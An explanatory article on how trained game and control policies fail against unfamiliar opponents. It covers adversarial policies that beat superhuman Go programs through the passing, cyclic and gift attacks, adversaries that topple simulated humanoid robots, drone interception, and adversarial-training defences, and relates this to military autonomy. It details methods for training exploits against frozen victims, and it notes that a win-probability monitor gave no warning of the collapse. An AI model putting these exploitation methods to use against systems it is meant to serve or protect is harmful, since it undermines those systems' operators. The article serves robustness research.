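# How learned policies behave when opponents do something new: evidence from games and its bearing on military crises

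## What does it mean for a learned policy to be outside its training?

A learned policy is a rule, acquired by training, that maps what a system observes to what it does. Engineers use such rules to play board games, fly drones and steer boats. The training usually takes place in simulation, where a machine can make millions of attempts without breaking anything. Some policies that play a game better than any person have lost to opponents whose play was unlike anything in their training. Armed forces have begun to train policies in simulation too, and in a military crisis the opponent may well do something that nobody simulated.

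Suppose a patrol boat must hold a line across a strait. Sometimes another vessel heads straight for it, and the boat has to turn away or hold its course. It observes the other vessel's distance, bearing and speed. The designers give the boat one point for every minute on the line and subtract 100 for a collision. These numbers are rewards, and training aims to produce a policy that collects as much reward as possible, on average, over a whole patrol. The designers don't specify the distance at which the boat should turn. A simulator, which is a program that moves both vessels according to simulated physics and an assumption about how the other captain behaves, runs many encounters, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Researchers call this trial-and-error method reinforcement learning.

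Suppose that turning away takes the patrol boat off the line for ten minutes and so loses it ten points, and that when the boat holds its course, the simulated captains give way 95 times in 100 and collide with it the other five. Holding then loses 5 points on average (a 5% chance of losing 100), compared with 10 for turning, so training will settle on holding. If the simulated captains give way only 80 times in 100, holding loses 20 points on average, and the finished policy turns away every time. The boat and the rewards are the same in both cases, but the assumed habits of other people differ, and training builds those habits into the policy.

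*Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Beason, Novitzky and colleagues, 2024) comes fairly close to this. It reports matches at sea between small unmanned boats, two against two. In the autumn 2023 matches, boats running policies trained in a simulator did worse than boats running hand-written rules. Formally, a policy in the paper assigns a probability to every available action in every state of the game, so it may randomise.

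A programmer can write a script for the other captain in a simulator, or the designers can use self-play, in which a policy improves by playing against copies of itself. Self-play needs no human examples and supplies an opponent of about the right strength at every stage. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a policy trained this way for an online strategy game with hidden information. The reward depended only on winning or losing, and training took seven days on four graphics processors. The policy then beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

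Many game programs add search to the policy. Before each move, the program plays out possible continuations inside its model of the game and compares the results. The patrol boat would run its simulator forward from the present position, once holding and once turning. Search visits are the number of positions the program examines before a move, and more visits mean stronger play. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) traces the combination of search with self-play to AlphaGo, which beat human champions at Go, and to its successors. Search also has to predict the opponent's replies. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) explains that in ordinary self-play the program predicts them with its own policy. This makes sense when the opponent is a copy of the program, but against an unfamiliar opponent the program may search continuations that the opponent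 will never choose.

### The opponent as part of the training distribution

The training distribution is the range of situations a policy met in training, together with how often it met each. A situation that was absent or very rare in training is out of distribution. A policy's own moves affect what it observes next, and in a contest so do the opponent's. If the simulated captains always approach from the north, a vessel approaching from the south is missing from the training distribution, even though the simulator could have produced one at any time. For a program that sorts photographs, by contrast, whoever collected the photographs fixed the distribution, and the program's answers don't affect which picture comes next.

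A drone experiment shows how much this can matter. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) trained teams of three simulated drones to catch a fourth in a net within ten seconds. One team practised only against a scripted evader, which flew away from its pursuers by a fixed formula. The team caught that evader in 65.2% of 10,000 trials, but caught the strongest learned evader in only 3.5%. The learned evader seldom won by outlasting the pursuers, who crashed in 84.3% of the trials against it. The pursuers' bodies, the arena and the physics were the same as in training, but the target's new way of flying was enough to draw them into manoeuvres they could not control.

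Another team trained against a varied pool of learned evaders, with the harder ones appearing more often. It caught the scripted evader 88.1% of the time and the strongest learned one 88.4%. The second figure should be read with some caution, because that evader came from the same training process and was not a new opponent. The team also caught evaders from two other training runs more than 90% of the time, but those were weaker flyers. The comparison did not include a new evader trained solely to beat the finished team, which would have been the harder test.

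### Shift by chance and shift by design

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained in and those it is used in, and it often happens by chance. Batista, Aravecchia and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control*, trained a policy in simulation to steer a 1.35-metre catamaran over floating waste, then tested it on real water. They bolted a 4 kg weight to one side and towed a net of half-filled bottles off centre. The boat took about 14% longer per metre and used about 27% more energy, but it kept a straight course. A conventional controller, which works from an explicit model of the boat, slowed down by about 15%.

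The policy coped with the added weight because, in that respect, the disturbed boat was still inside the training distribution. During training the simulator had varied the boat's drag, motor power and balance, moving the centre of mass by up to 10 cm. A 4 kg weight 38 cm off centre on a 36 kg boat moves it by roughly 4 cm. But the real motor electronics also limited how fast a command could change, which the simulator did not model, and a swing from full reverse to full ahead took about two seconds. This caused trouble when the target was close and well off to one side, because the boat had to turn on the spot and it overshot.

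Unlike wind or worn electronics, an opponent may look for a policy's weak points. If a policy fails in one situation in a thousand, chance will produce that situation about once in a thousand encounters, and a designer may reasonably accept that. An opponent who has found the situation can produce it every time. Finding it is easier when the policy is fixed, since anyone with a copy can rehearse against it in private. A patrol boat that always holds its course is vulnerable to a captain who has decided not to give way. A boat that always turns is no safer, because a rival can clear the strait by heading towards it again and again, at no risk.

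### Exploitability

Game theorists have a measure for this kind of weakness. A game is zero-sum when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. For a two-player zero-sum game, Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, define the exploitability of a strategy as the amount that a best-responding adversary wins beyond the value of the game. In symbols:

exploitability(π) = max over τ of u(τ, π) − v

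Here π is the policy being examined, and τ ranges over all possible opponents. The term u(τ, π) is the average amount τ wins against π, and v is what the opponent would win if both sides played perfectly.

In rock-paper-scissors, with a win scored as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, v is 0 by symmetry. If a player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of games and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 a game. Always playing rock gains 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, and always playing scissors gains 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10. No mix of these replies can beat always playing paper, so the player's exploitability is 0.10.

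The player's record might never show this weakness. The player breaks even against someone who picks at random and comes out ahead against someone who favors scissors. Only an opponent who leans towards paper beats the player on average, so a long list of victories is weak evidence about the worst case. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, but also wins nothing, on average, from someone who plays rock every time.

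The same game shows why self-play offers no automatic protection. A learner who trains only against its latest copy answers rock with paper, then paper with scissors, then scissors with rock, and repeats the cycle forever. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge on unexploitable play. Practical versions approximate this by keeping old copies in the pool of opponents. In the drone experiment, pursuers that trained with a pool caught the strongest evader in 88.4% of trials, compared with 22.5% for pursuers that trained only against the newest evader.

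Nobody can compute the maximum in the formula for a large game, because it covers every possible opponent, and Go has about 10 to the power 172 positions. Researchers can still train an adversarial policy, one that learns to beat a particular fixed policy (the victim) through legal moves. Whatever it wins is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a Go program stronger than any human. The adversary won almost every game, though most amateurs can defeat it.

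### Drifting off course without an opponent

A policy can also end up outside its training through its own mistakes. The clearest analysis concerns imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded choices. Suppose the patrol boat learns from the logbooks of a very good captain. She never strays more than 50 metres from the line, so the boat has no examples of how to get back from 200. A small steering error takes it a little way out, where it copies her judgement slightly less well and is more likely to make another error. Robots still have this problem. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes robots that reach situations unlikely under the expert's demonstrations and make further errors there.

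*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper bound on how much worse than the expert an imitating policy can do. The task lasts T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the policy departs from the expert's choice with probability e per step, measured in the situations the expert visits. The policy's total loss can then exceed the expert's by as much as e times T squared. If the policy stayed in familiar situations and each mistake affected only one step, the excess would be at most e times T. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the first limit is 10 and the second is 0.1.

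*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short, informal argument for the square. The chance that the first mistake falls at step t is e(1 − e)^(t−1). If the policy fails at every step from then on, it loses T − t + 1 steps, so earlier mistakes lead to larger losses. Weighting each loss by its probability and adding them up gives an expected loss of about 4.9 steps for the same numbers. That is about half the bound, but some fifty times the 0.1 expected from a policy that recovers after each mistake. The loss can't exceed T, which is failure at every step. At 1,000 steps with the same error rate, the bound equals T and no longer guarantees anything.

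This bound is a worst case. Some problems reach it, but in many tasks mistakes can be corrected. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a milder bound. If e is measured in the situations that the policy itself brings about, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the later cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the excess cost is at most u times e times T. When a boat is slightly off its line, u is small because a good captain would soon bring it back. After a collision no captain can help, so u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T. To get a low error rate in the situations the learner reaches, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell let it steer, ask the expert what she would have done at each point, and add her answers to the training data.

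Later work has tightened the bound in some settings and found worse growth in others. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that with a different training objective, the error of plain copying grows only in proportion to T, provided that the expert does not randomise and that one policy the learner can represent serves for every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that when actions vary smoothly, as rudder angle and thrust do, the error of a simple, smooth policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid this problem.

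Self-play partly solves this problem, because the policy practises in situations that its own moves create, but it doesn't expose the policy to an unfamiliar opponent's moves. All of these bounds also assume that the world responds to the policy's actions in the same way during use as in training, and an inventive opponent can break that assumption.

### Three kinds of novelty

An opponent can be new to a policy in three ways, and more practice in the same simulator would help with only some of them.

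One way a policy can be outside its training is to face unfamiliar play within known rules. For example, a vessel might close to 400 metres, stop, back away and approach again, repeating this for an hour. The simulator allowed each of those moves, but no simulated captain combined them this way. Longer or more varied training could in principle have covered this, though it is unclear how much of such play training can cover in practice. The attacks on Go programs are of this kind, since the adversary only places stones or passes.

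An opponent can also make a move that the model left out. For example, the vessel might trail a floating rope to foul the patrol boat's propellers. If the simulator has no ropes, the policy will never encounter one, however long it trains, and search will never consider one. The boat may also be unable to detect the rope, because it observes only distance, bearing and speed. Somebody has to think of the rope first and add it to the model. The motor delay that upset Batista and colleagues' catamaran was also missing from the model, though no opponent was trying to exploit it.

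Finally, the opponent may have unfamiliar aims or conventions. Perhaps the approaching captain has orders to look determined but never to collide. The two sides then compete for the strait but share an interest in avoiding a crash, which makes the contest mixed-motive. Exploitability is the wrong measure for such a contest because it assumes an opponent whose every gain is the policy's loss. The boat can't see the captain's orders, and a bluff and an attack can look identical at 400 metres. Beason and colleagues list an adversary's intent among the things their vessels could not observe. Boats may collide even when both sides want to avoid it. Suppose two navies train their boats separately, and one fleet learns to swerve left in a head-on approach while the other learns to swerve right. Boats from the same fleet always pass each other safely, but boats from different fleets swerve towards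 the same stretch of water.

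## How can a weak opponent beat a policy stronger than any human?

Before anyone attacked Go programs this way, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) did something similar with simulated robots, where the effect is easier to see. In *Adversarial Policies*, they trained new opponents to beat policies that other researchers had trained to control jointed figures in a physics simulator.

Three of the games use humanoid figures. In a penalty shootout, a kicker tries to put a ball past a goalkeeper. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In sumo, two figures share a round arena, and the one still standing after the other falls wins. Each policy observes the positions and speeds of its own joints, the forces on them, and the positions of the opponent's joints. The policies had learned by self-play over 680 to 1,360 million time steps, practising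 against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents.

Gleave and colleagues froze one of these policies, the victim, and trained an adversary against it. Freezing the victim turns a two-player game into a one-player game. Suppose the next state of the game depends on the current state s, the adversary's action a and the victim's action b, through a rule T(s, a, b). If b always comes from the same policy π, the adversary faces a simpler rule:

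T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π(· | s)

Because the victim's policy is frozen, it is part of the adversary's environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning can work out how to exploit it. The adversary needed unlimited games against the victim but no access to its internal workings. Gleave and colleagues argue that a frozen victim is realistic because engineers usually stop changing a safety-critical system once they have validated it, to avoid introducing new faults through retraining.

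Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as its victim, in about eight hours on four processor cores. Its only reward came at the end of a match. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker won 86% of matches, whereas the blocker from the original self-play won 47%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted posture, and the runner fell over without being touched. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* describes a similar result in the penalty shootout, where the goalkeeper drops to the ground and wiggles its legs while the striker shuffles sideways, waves an arm and topples.

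In sumo, a figure that lies down loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the arena. One of the three sumo victims fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the kneeling adversary won 62% and 45% of the time, less often than ordinary opponents did.

### Hiding the adversary from the victim

The runner might have fallen because the blocker's body got in its way or because of what the runner observed. To find out which, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a false reading of the blocker's position, fixed at a typical starting point. As expected, the runner did worse against the ordinary blocker with this false reading, losing 78% of matches instead of 47%. But it won 99% of matches against the adversary, which had therefore been winning almost entirely by influencing what the runner observed.

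The ordinary blocker does better than the one lying on the ground against a blinded runner, but worse against a sighted one. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, compares this to rock-paper-scissors and finds it surprising, because professionals reliably beat amateurs in real football and sumo. He adds that testers would have trouble finding such a weakness by hand, since these adversaries don't look like challenging opponents.

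The researchers also recorded 128 activations in each victim, which are intermediate numbers a neural network computes as it turns observations into actions. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from 20,000 time steps of play against a familiar opponent, then used it to score how likely the activations were when the victim faced other opponents. The adversary produced the least likely activations of all. Other self-play opponents that the victim had not trained with produced activations nearly as likely as the familiar opponent's, except in sumo. This is fairly direct evidence that the adversary had pushed its victim out of distribution.

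Most unfamiliar behaviour left the victims able to win. An opponent that moved its limbs at random produced activations in the victim almost as unusual as the adversary did, but it won less than 1% of matches in sumo and You Shall Not Pass. An opponent that lay limp also won less than 1% in those games. Both did better as goalkeepers, winning 30% to 50%, but a goalkeeper also wins when the striker misses. The adversary's training was a search for the unfamiliar behaviour that made victims fall over.

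An adversary may also do better when it controls more of what the victim observes. The adversary did much worse when the sumo players had four-legged bodies instead of humanoid ones. A humanoid victim observes 24 numbers that come from the opponent's joints, while a four-legged victim observes only 15, which leaves less room for a harmful combination. But this comparison covers only two bodies, and a four-legged body is also harder to knock over.

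### Training an adversary for Go

These stumbling figures were not experts, and it was reasonable to hope that a much stronger policy would not have such weaknesses. Wang and colleagues chose to attack the Go program KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty crossings next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the group comes off the board. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. The player with more points wins, counting their stones on the board and the empty territory those stones surround.

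KataGo's neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning, and its search uses both. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network without search plays at about the level of a top-100 European player, and that KataGo is stronger than any human when it uses more than 128 search visits per move.

Their adversary played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from positions where it was the adversary's turn, since learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo. It could query KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's weights.

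The main change was to the search. To decide which continuation to explore next, a program of this kind follows, at each position x on its own turn, the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average estimated chance of winning across the positions explored so far after c, and p(c) is the probability that the network assigns to the move. N(x) and N(c) count the positions explored so far from x and from c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves with high estimates so far, and the second favours moves that have a high network probability but that the search has rarely tried. In ordinary self-play, the search uses the same kind of formula for the opponent's turns, assuming that the opponent picks whatever is worst for the searcher. It therefore spends little time on lines that depend on the opponent blundering.

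The adversary's search replaced that assumption with predictions from KataGo's own network. Whenever it was KataGo's turn, the search drew a move from the network's move probabilities. If KataGo tended to blunder in some position, the adversary could plan for the blunder. These predictions imitated KataGo without search, so they underestimated KataGo when it was searching. A more exact version ran KataGo's full search for every predicted reply, but this multiplied the adversary's computing by the number of visits KataGo used, so the researchers trained with the less exact version.

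An adversary that starts from random play would lose every game against a program as strong as KataGo, so the researchers trained it against progressively stronger versions. It began with an early published version and moved to the next whenever it won more than half of its games, until it reached the strongest network. In the longer of the two training runs, the researchers then raised KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits a move, and required a 75% win rate before each step. The adversary also had to predict details such as which player would own each crossing at the end, so it could learn something from games it lost.

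### The passing trick

The first adversary trained only against KataGo without search. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network. Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversary won by claiming one corner and leaving scattered stones inside the areas that KataGo dominated. Human players would agree that those stones were hopeless and remove them, giving KataGo an easy win. The computer rules used here instead score the board as it stands, so KataGo earned no points for territory that still had enemy stones in it. KataGo passed before clearing the stones away, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

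Wang and colleagues dispute the suggestion that KataGo was simply following human custom. They point out that it had trained under these rules more often than under any other set, and that they had switched off its optional features for human-style scoring. KataGo's forecast was also badly wrong. Over 250 games, it expected to win by an average of 134.5 points after its final move, when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

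A little search largely protected KataGo. The adversary's win rate fell to about 15% when KataGo used 8 visits a move, and at 32 visits the attack no longer worked. The researchers also hard-coded a rule that forbade KataGo to pass until its only legal moves were inside territory that could not be captured. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The patched program was about as strong as before, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the original.

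The fix also left KataGo unable to pass in some positions where passing is the right choice because whoever moves first in a certain spot loses stones there. Wang and colleagues trained another adversary, starting from an early KataGo network instead of from scratch. It learned to set up such positions and consistently beat the patched program, though it lost to the original.

### The cyclic attack

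Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure against the patched KataGo, starting from a random network and giving the victim more search as training went on. This produced a different style of play, which they call the cyclic attack.

One of the analysed games shows how the adversary can win. Its opening moves were poor, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%. Around move 20 the adversary began placing a small block of stones in one quarter of the board, where by ordinary standards the block was already lost. KataGo surrounded it. Elsewhere the adversary kept close to the edges, and KataGo took most of the centre. From move 74, over more than a hundred moves, the adversary gradually surrounded the ring of KataGo stones that enclosed its block. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that would be trivial for any human of its usual strength.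 It played elsewhere, and after that it could not prevent the capture.

| KataGo version and search visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Patched, no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched, 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original, 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original, 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original, 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 visits a move throughout. The last figure comes from fifty games, so it could easily be a dozen points off either way, but it is far from zero. At ten million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

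This attack took much more compute to train than the passing trick. It used 2,223 days of V100 time, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, although an earlier version trained with 7.6% won 94% of games against the patched program with 4,096 visits. Most of the compute went to running KataGo's search during practice games. The adversary played about a million training games, compared with 56.6 million for KataGo.

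More search helps KataGo in some positions. The researchers took ten positions from games it lost to an early version of the adversary, each the last point at which KataGo could still have won. With 1,600 visits it chose a losing move in all ten, and with 500,000 it chose a winning move in eight. After the adversary trained against deeper search, the average gap between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture grew from 6.4 moves to 8.4. The researchers then picked five positions from games this later adversary had won against a million visits. Given a billion visits in each, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

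David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the network miscounts the liberties of groups that form a ring. It judges a group's safety by passing information from each crossing to its neighbours. This gives the right count along a chain of stones with two ends, but around a ring the network cannot detect when the count has returned to its starting point, so it adds the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties might register as having twelve or eighteen, and a group with eighteen liberties needs no defending. Wang and colleagues' analysis of KataGo's activations doesn't settle whether this is right, but the hypothesis fits KataGo's failure to respond to the wall.

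Greater playing strength seems to have made KataGo more vulnerable in one respect. About 40% of the way through its training, the adversary was winning with a cruder method, in which it gave up most of the board and then captured one huge group that was short of liberties. KataGo's strongest network, without search, consistently lost to this. A much earlier and weaker KataGo network lost less and less often as the adversary refined the method. A Go expert on the team, who looked at five games for each stage, thought that the weak network had also missed the danger, but that it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. A stronger player doesn't waste moves on a group it judges to be safe, so it depends more on that judgement being right.

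### Confident until the capture

KataGo estimates its chance of winning at every turn. The estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often one move before the adversary captured the ring. By then the game had usually been lost for a while. In the game described above, play continued for 109 moves after the ring could no longer be saved. In some games the estimate swung wildly from one move to the next before it consistently indicated a loss.

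The adversary's estimates changed more slowly than KataGo's and were less extreme. In the passing games, its network's estimate of its chance of winning averaged 98.6% near the end, and it won 98.8% of the time. So a network of the same general design could judge these positions accurately from the board once it had trained on them. A run-time monitor that relied on KataGo's estimate would have given no warning until it was too late.

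The collapse is so abrupt because the adversary gives away most of the board to build the trap, and the result then depends on a single capture. The final margins are therefore large. *Cyclic attack*, a page of game records from the same project, shows eight games against the version with ten million visits. The adversary won six, by between 89.5 and 167.5 points, and lost two, by 127.5 and 282.5.

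### Amateurs beat the adversary, and people can copy it

One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points with one colour and by 65.5 with the other, and beat the passing adversary overwhelmingly. Wang and colleagues also put the cyclic adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than a human's, which must have hurt it. The researchers doubt that a better model of human opponents would have made much difference, because the adversary did poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

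It also did badly against other programs. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both stronger than any human at the settings used. These win rates are high for a beginner, since even the best human players almost never win such games, but they are far below 97%.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, took the method much further by studying the adversary's games and then playing without computer help. On the public server, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program available, which had no connection with the team. He beat it again after giving it nine free stones, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits a move. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs.

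The difference between Pelrine and the adversary probably comes from what each had learned. The adversary had learned moves that worked against KataGo's particular replies, and Leela Zero replies differently. Pelrine understood the plan, which was to get the program to surround a small group, surround the program's encircling stones in turn, and capture them before the program defended. He could adapt that plan when the program did something unexpected. Anyone who learns of a general weakness like this in a program that is open to study can therefore try it against one that isn't, without the computing power that went into finding it.

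### In what sense were the positions out of distribution?

The adversary made only legal moves, so KataGo's training simulator could have produced any of these games. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) point out more generally in *Approximate Exploitability* that other players can cause distribution shift "through entirely valid play", whether on purpose or by playing badly.

Wang and colleagues conjecture that the positions in the passing games were very unlike those in self-play. They did not measure how often such positions came up in KataGo's training, or how unusual its activations were, as Gleave and colleagues had done with the robots. They note that large rings are possible in normal play but very uncommon. If Wu's hypothesis is right, a method of counting that fails only on rings would have done KataGo almost no harm in self-play, so training would have done little to correct it.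 Both players in self-play are also the same program, so if one copy misjudges a ring as safe, the other is unlikely to try to capture it.

Some experiments narrow down what was unfamiliar to KataGo. In several positions, researchers broke the ring by changing the colour or place of one or two stones. The change made almost no difference to the score, which groups were safe or the best next move, yet in two of these positions it drastically altered the judgement of many versions of KataGo. Inside the network, the activations for the original and altered boards were fairly similar up to the 25th layer, but a few components differed sharply in the 26th. The network therefore seems to have misread the ring and handled nearly everything else about the position normally. The strange opening moves and the abandoned centre did not mislead it.

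Strange play alone wasn't enough in Go either. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo against four simple scripts. One played at random, one played around the edge, one spiralled inwards, and one copied KataGo's moves in mirror image. None did well against the patched program. The exception was an older version of KataGo, which lost every game to the random and edge-playing scripts when it had neither search nor the patch. It became much harder to beat with four search visits per move.

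So "out of distribution" covers two different kinds of failure. The robots' activations were abnormal as a whole, and a detector comparing them with past records might have flagged them. KataGo's failure seems to have depended on one rare feature in a position that may otherwise have been ordinary input for the network. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's overview page, reports that retraining on positions with rings weakened the original attack, but new variants still worked.

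### Are Go programs unusually fragile?

Wang and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. One version of it is that the weakness comes from a defect peculiar to KataGo. Timbers and colleagues provide some evidence against that, because they worked independently and attacked a different program, an unreleased replica of AlphaZero. KataGo's training method is modelled on AlphaZero, which learns by self-play.

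Their method is close to Wang and colleagues'. It freezes the victim, queries the victim's policy during search, and trains a network to win. They also checked it on small games and simple poker players, where the best possible result is known. Against an opponent playing a version of poker at random, a perfect exploiter wins 8,800 units, summed over both seats. Their method won 7,960, and an older method that relied on a hand-written rule of thumb won 5,690. A weak attack therefore makes the victim look safer than it is, and a failed attack doesn't show that no weakness exists.

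According to Wang and colleagues, Timbers and colleagues' adversary won 90% of games against the AlphaZero replica when the replica played without search, and 65% when it used 800 visits per move. The replica's strength is harder to judge because it had never played KataGo or any person. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate it through chains of results against other programs. Depending on the chain, the replica with 800 visits ranks anywhere from roughly the 300th-best human player to slightly better than Lee Sedol, the champion AlphaGo beat in 2016. These estimates all assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, and the adversaries show that this assumption is unreliable.

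The weakness also appears in more than one type of neural network. The programs that people have beaten with cyclic attacks are all convolutional, meaning that they process the board through small neighbouring patches. The project's page *Vision transformer* describes a Go program that uses a transformer instead, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. At just below superhuman strength, it was still vulnerable to the original attack, which suggests that processing the board in small patches does not alone explain the trouble with large rings.

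This makes it unlikely that KataGo is a special case among Go programs, but it doesn't show that superhuman policies in other games are equally weak. The robot and drone policies failed in a similar way, but they weren't superhuman. Go also has features that help an attacker. One group can be worth more than a hundred points, so one misjudgement can lose a game that was nearly won. The cyclic adversary won only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, where there is room to build a ring. In a contest where an early advantage can't vanish all at once, an opponent as weak as this one might never catch up. Wang and colleagues recommend running the same attack on strong programs in other games, which would test properly whether they share the weakness.

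## Can more training remove the weakness?

If KataGo misjudged rings because its training games rarely contained them, the obvious remedy was to train it on some, and its developers began doing so in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on the original attack, tested this defence and two others. They thought Go should be an easy game in which to build a defence, because the programs are far stronger than people and a novice can easily learn to defend against the cyclic attack. In a zero-sum game, playing well against the most damaging possible opponent also doesn't have to conflict with playing well in general.

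The defences were judged mainly in two ways. The first is whether a program is human-robust, meaning that nobody can lure it into a losing blunder that a player of ordinary skill would avoid. The second is the least compute anyone would need to train an adversary that beats the program in a given share of games. Nobody can find that minimum exactly, since it covers every possible way of training, but each successful attack shows that it is no higher than the compute that attack used. Repeating the program's whole training would produce an equal opponent, which would win half its games against the program, so an attack is only interesting if it uses much less compute than that.

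### Practice on ring positions

Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games have started from hand-written ring positions. The share grew from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other kinds of ring. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary every time.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned that adversary, meaning they continued training it, against a KataGo network from May 2023 that had received five months of this practice. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than training a new network. The fine-tuned adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search visits. *Adversarial policies in Go* contrasts this with the passing trick, which a single hand-written rule had stopped.

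Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise against KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, which had practised about three times as much. They report that fine-tuning raised the adversary's win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence had used. They don't say how many visits KataGo had in those games, and the win rate depends heavily on that number. One fine-tuned adversary won 65% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits and 27% when it had 65,536. (KataGo needs only about 64 visits to be stronger than any human.) This adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original adversary had varied it. The researchers suspect that practice had blocked many versions of the attack, leaving fewer that worked.

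They also wanted to know whether KataGo had weaknesses unrelated to rings, so they started another adversary from an early version of Wang and colleagues' network, saved before it had discovered the cyclic attack. This adversary found the "gift" attack. Most Go rule sets include a superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier position on the board. The adversary sets up a spot where KataGo gives it two stones for no benefit and then needs to take one back. The superko rule forbids the recapture because it would recreate an earlier position, so a group of the adversary's that should have died survives.

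*Positional adversarial training*, a page from the same project, follows one such game. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and kept offering them. At move 344 the offer revived an entire enemy group, and at move 366 the same thing happened on the other side of the board, which lost KataGo the game. KataGo had trained under the superko rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. The gift adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much compute as KataGo.

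The researchers told David Wu about both attacks, and in February 2024 he added positions from them to the practice set. By May the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. The defence worked very well against attacks that Wu knew about. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the 2023 adversary against the May 2024 network. The new adversary builds a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits. Its training, including what it inherited from the 2023 adversary, came to 9% of KataGo's.

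### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu had few practice positions, and he could add an attack only after somebody had found it. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process, starting with the undefended 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they first trained the victim, which played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Then they froze the victim and trained the adversary until it won again or used up its compute budget.

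Each new victim soon beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from all previous rounds. But it rarely won every game, even though the adversaries still played badly apart from their one trick. The ninth adversary, which no victim had trained against, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Its training since the start of the project came to 26% of the final victim's, counting the training of the first eight adversaries as part of the victim's because the defence depended on them.

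The ninth adversary had an advantage because it was trained alongside its victim, so Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary that had access only to the finished program. With just under 5% of the victim's compute, it won 81% of games at 512 visits. It also won 13% without doing any search itself, so it wasn't just out-calculating the victim. It still used a ring, this time held together by normally unbreakable links between pairs of stones. The adversary threatens to cut one of these links, KataGo reinforces it, and the reinforcing stone fills the ring's last spare liberty. A human could avoid this by playing elsewhere.

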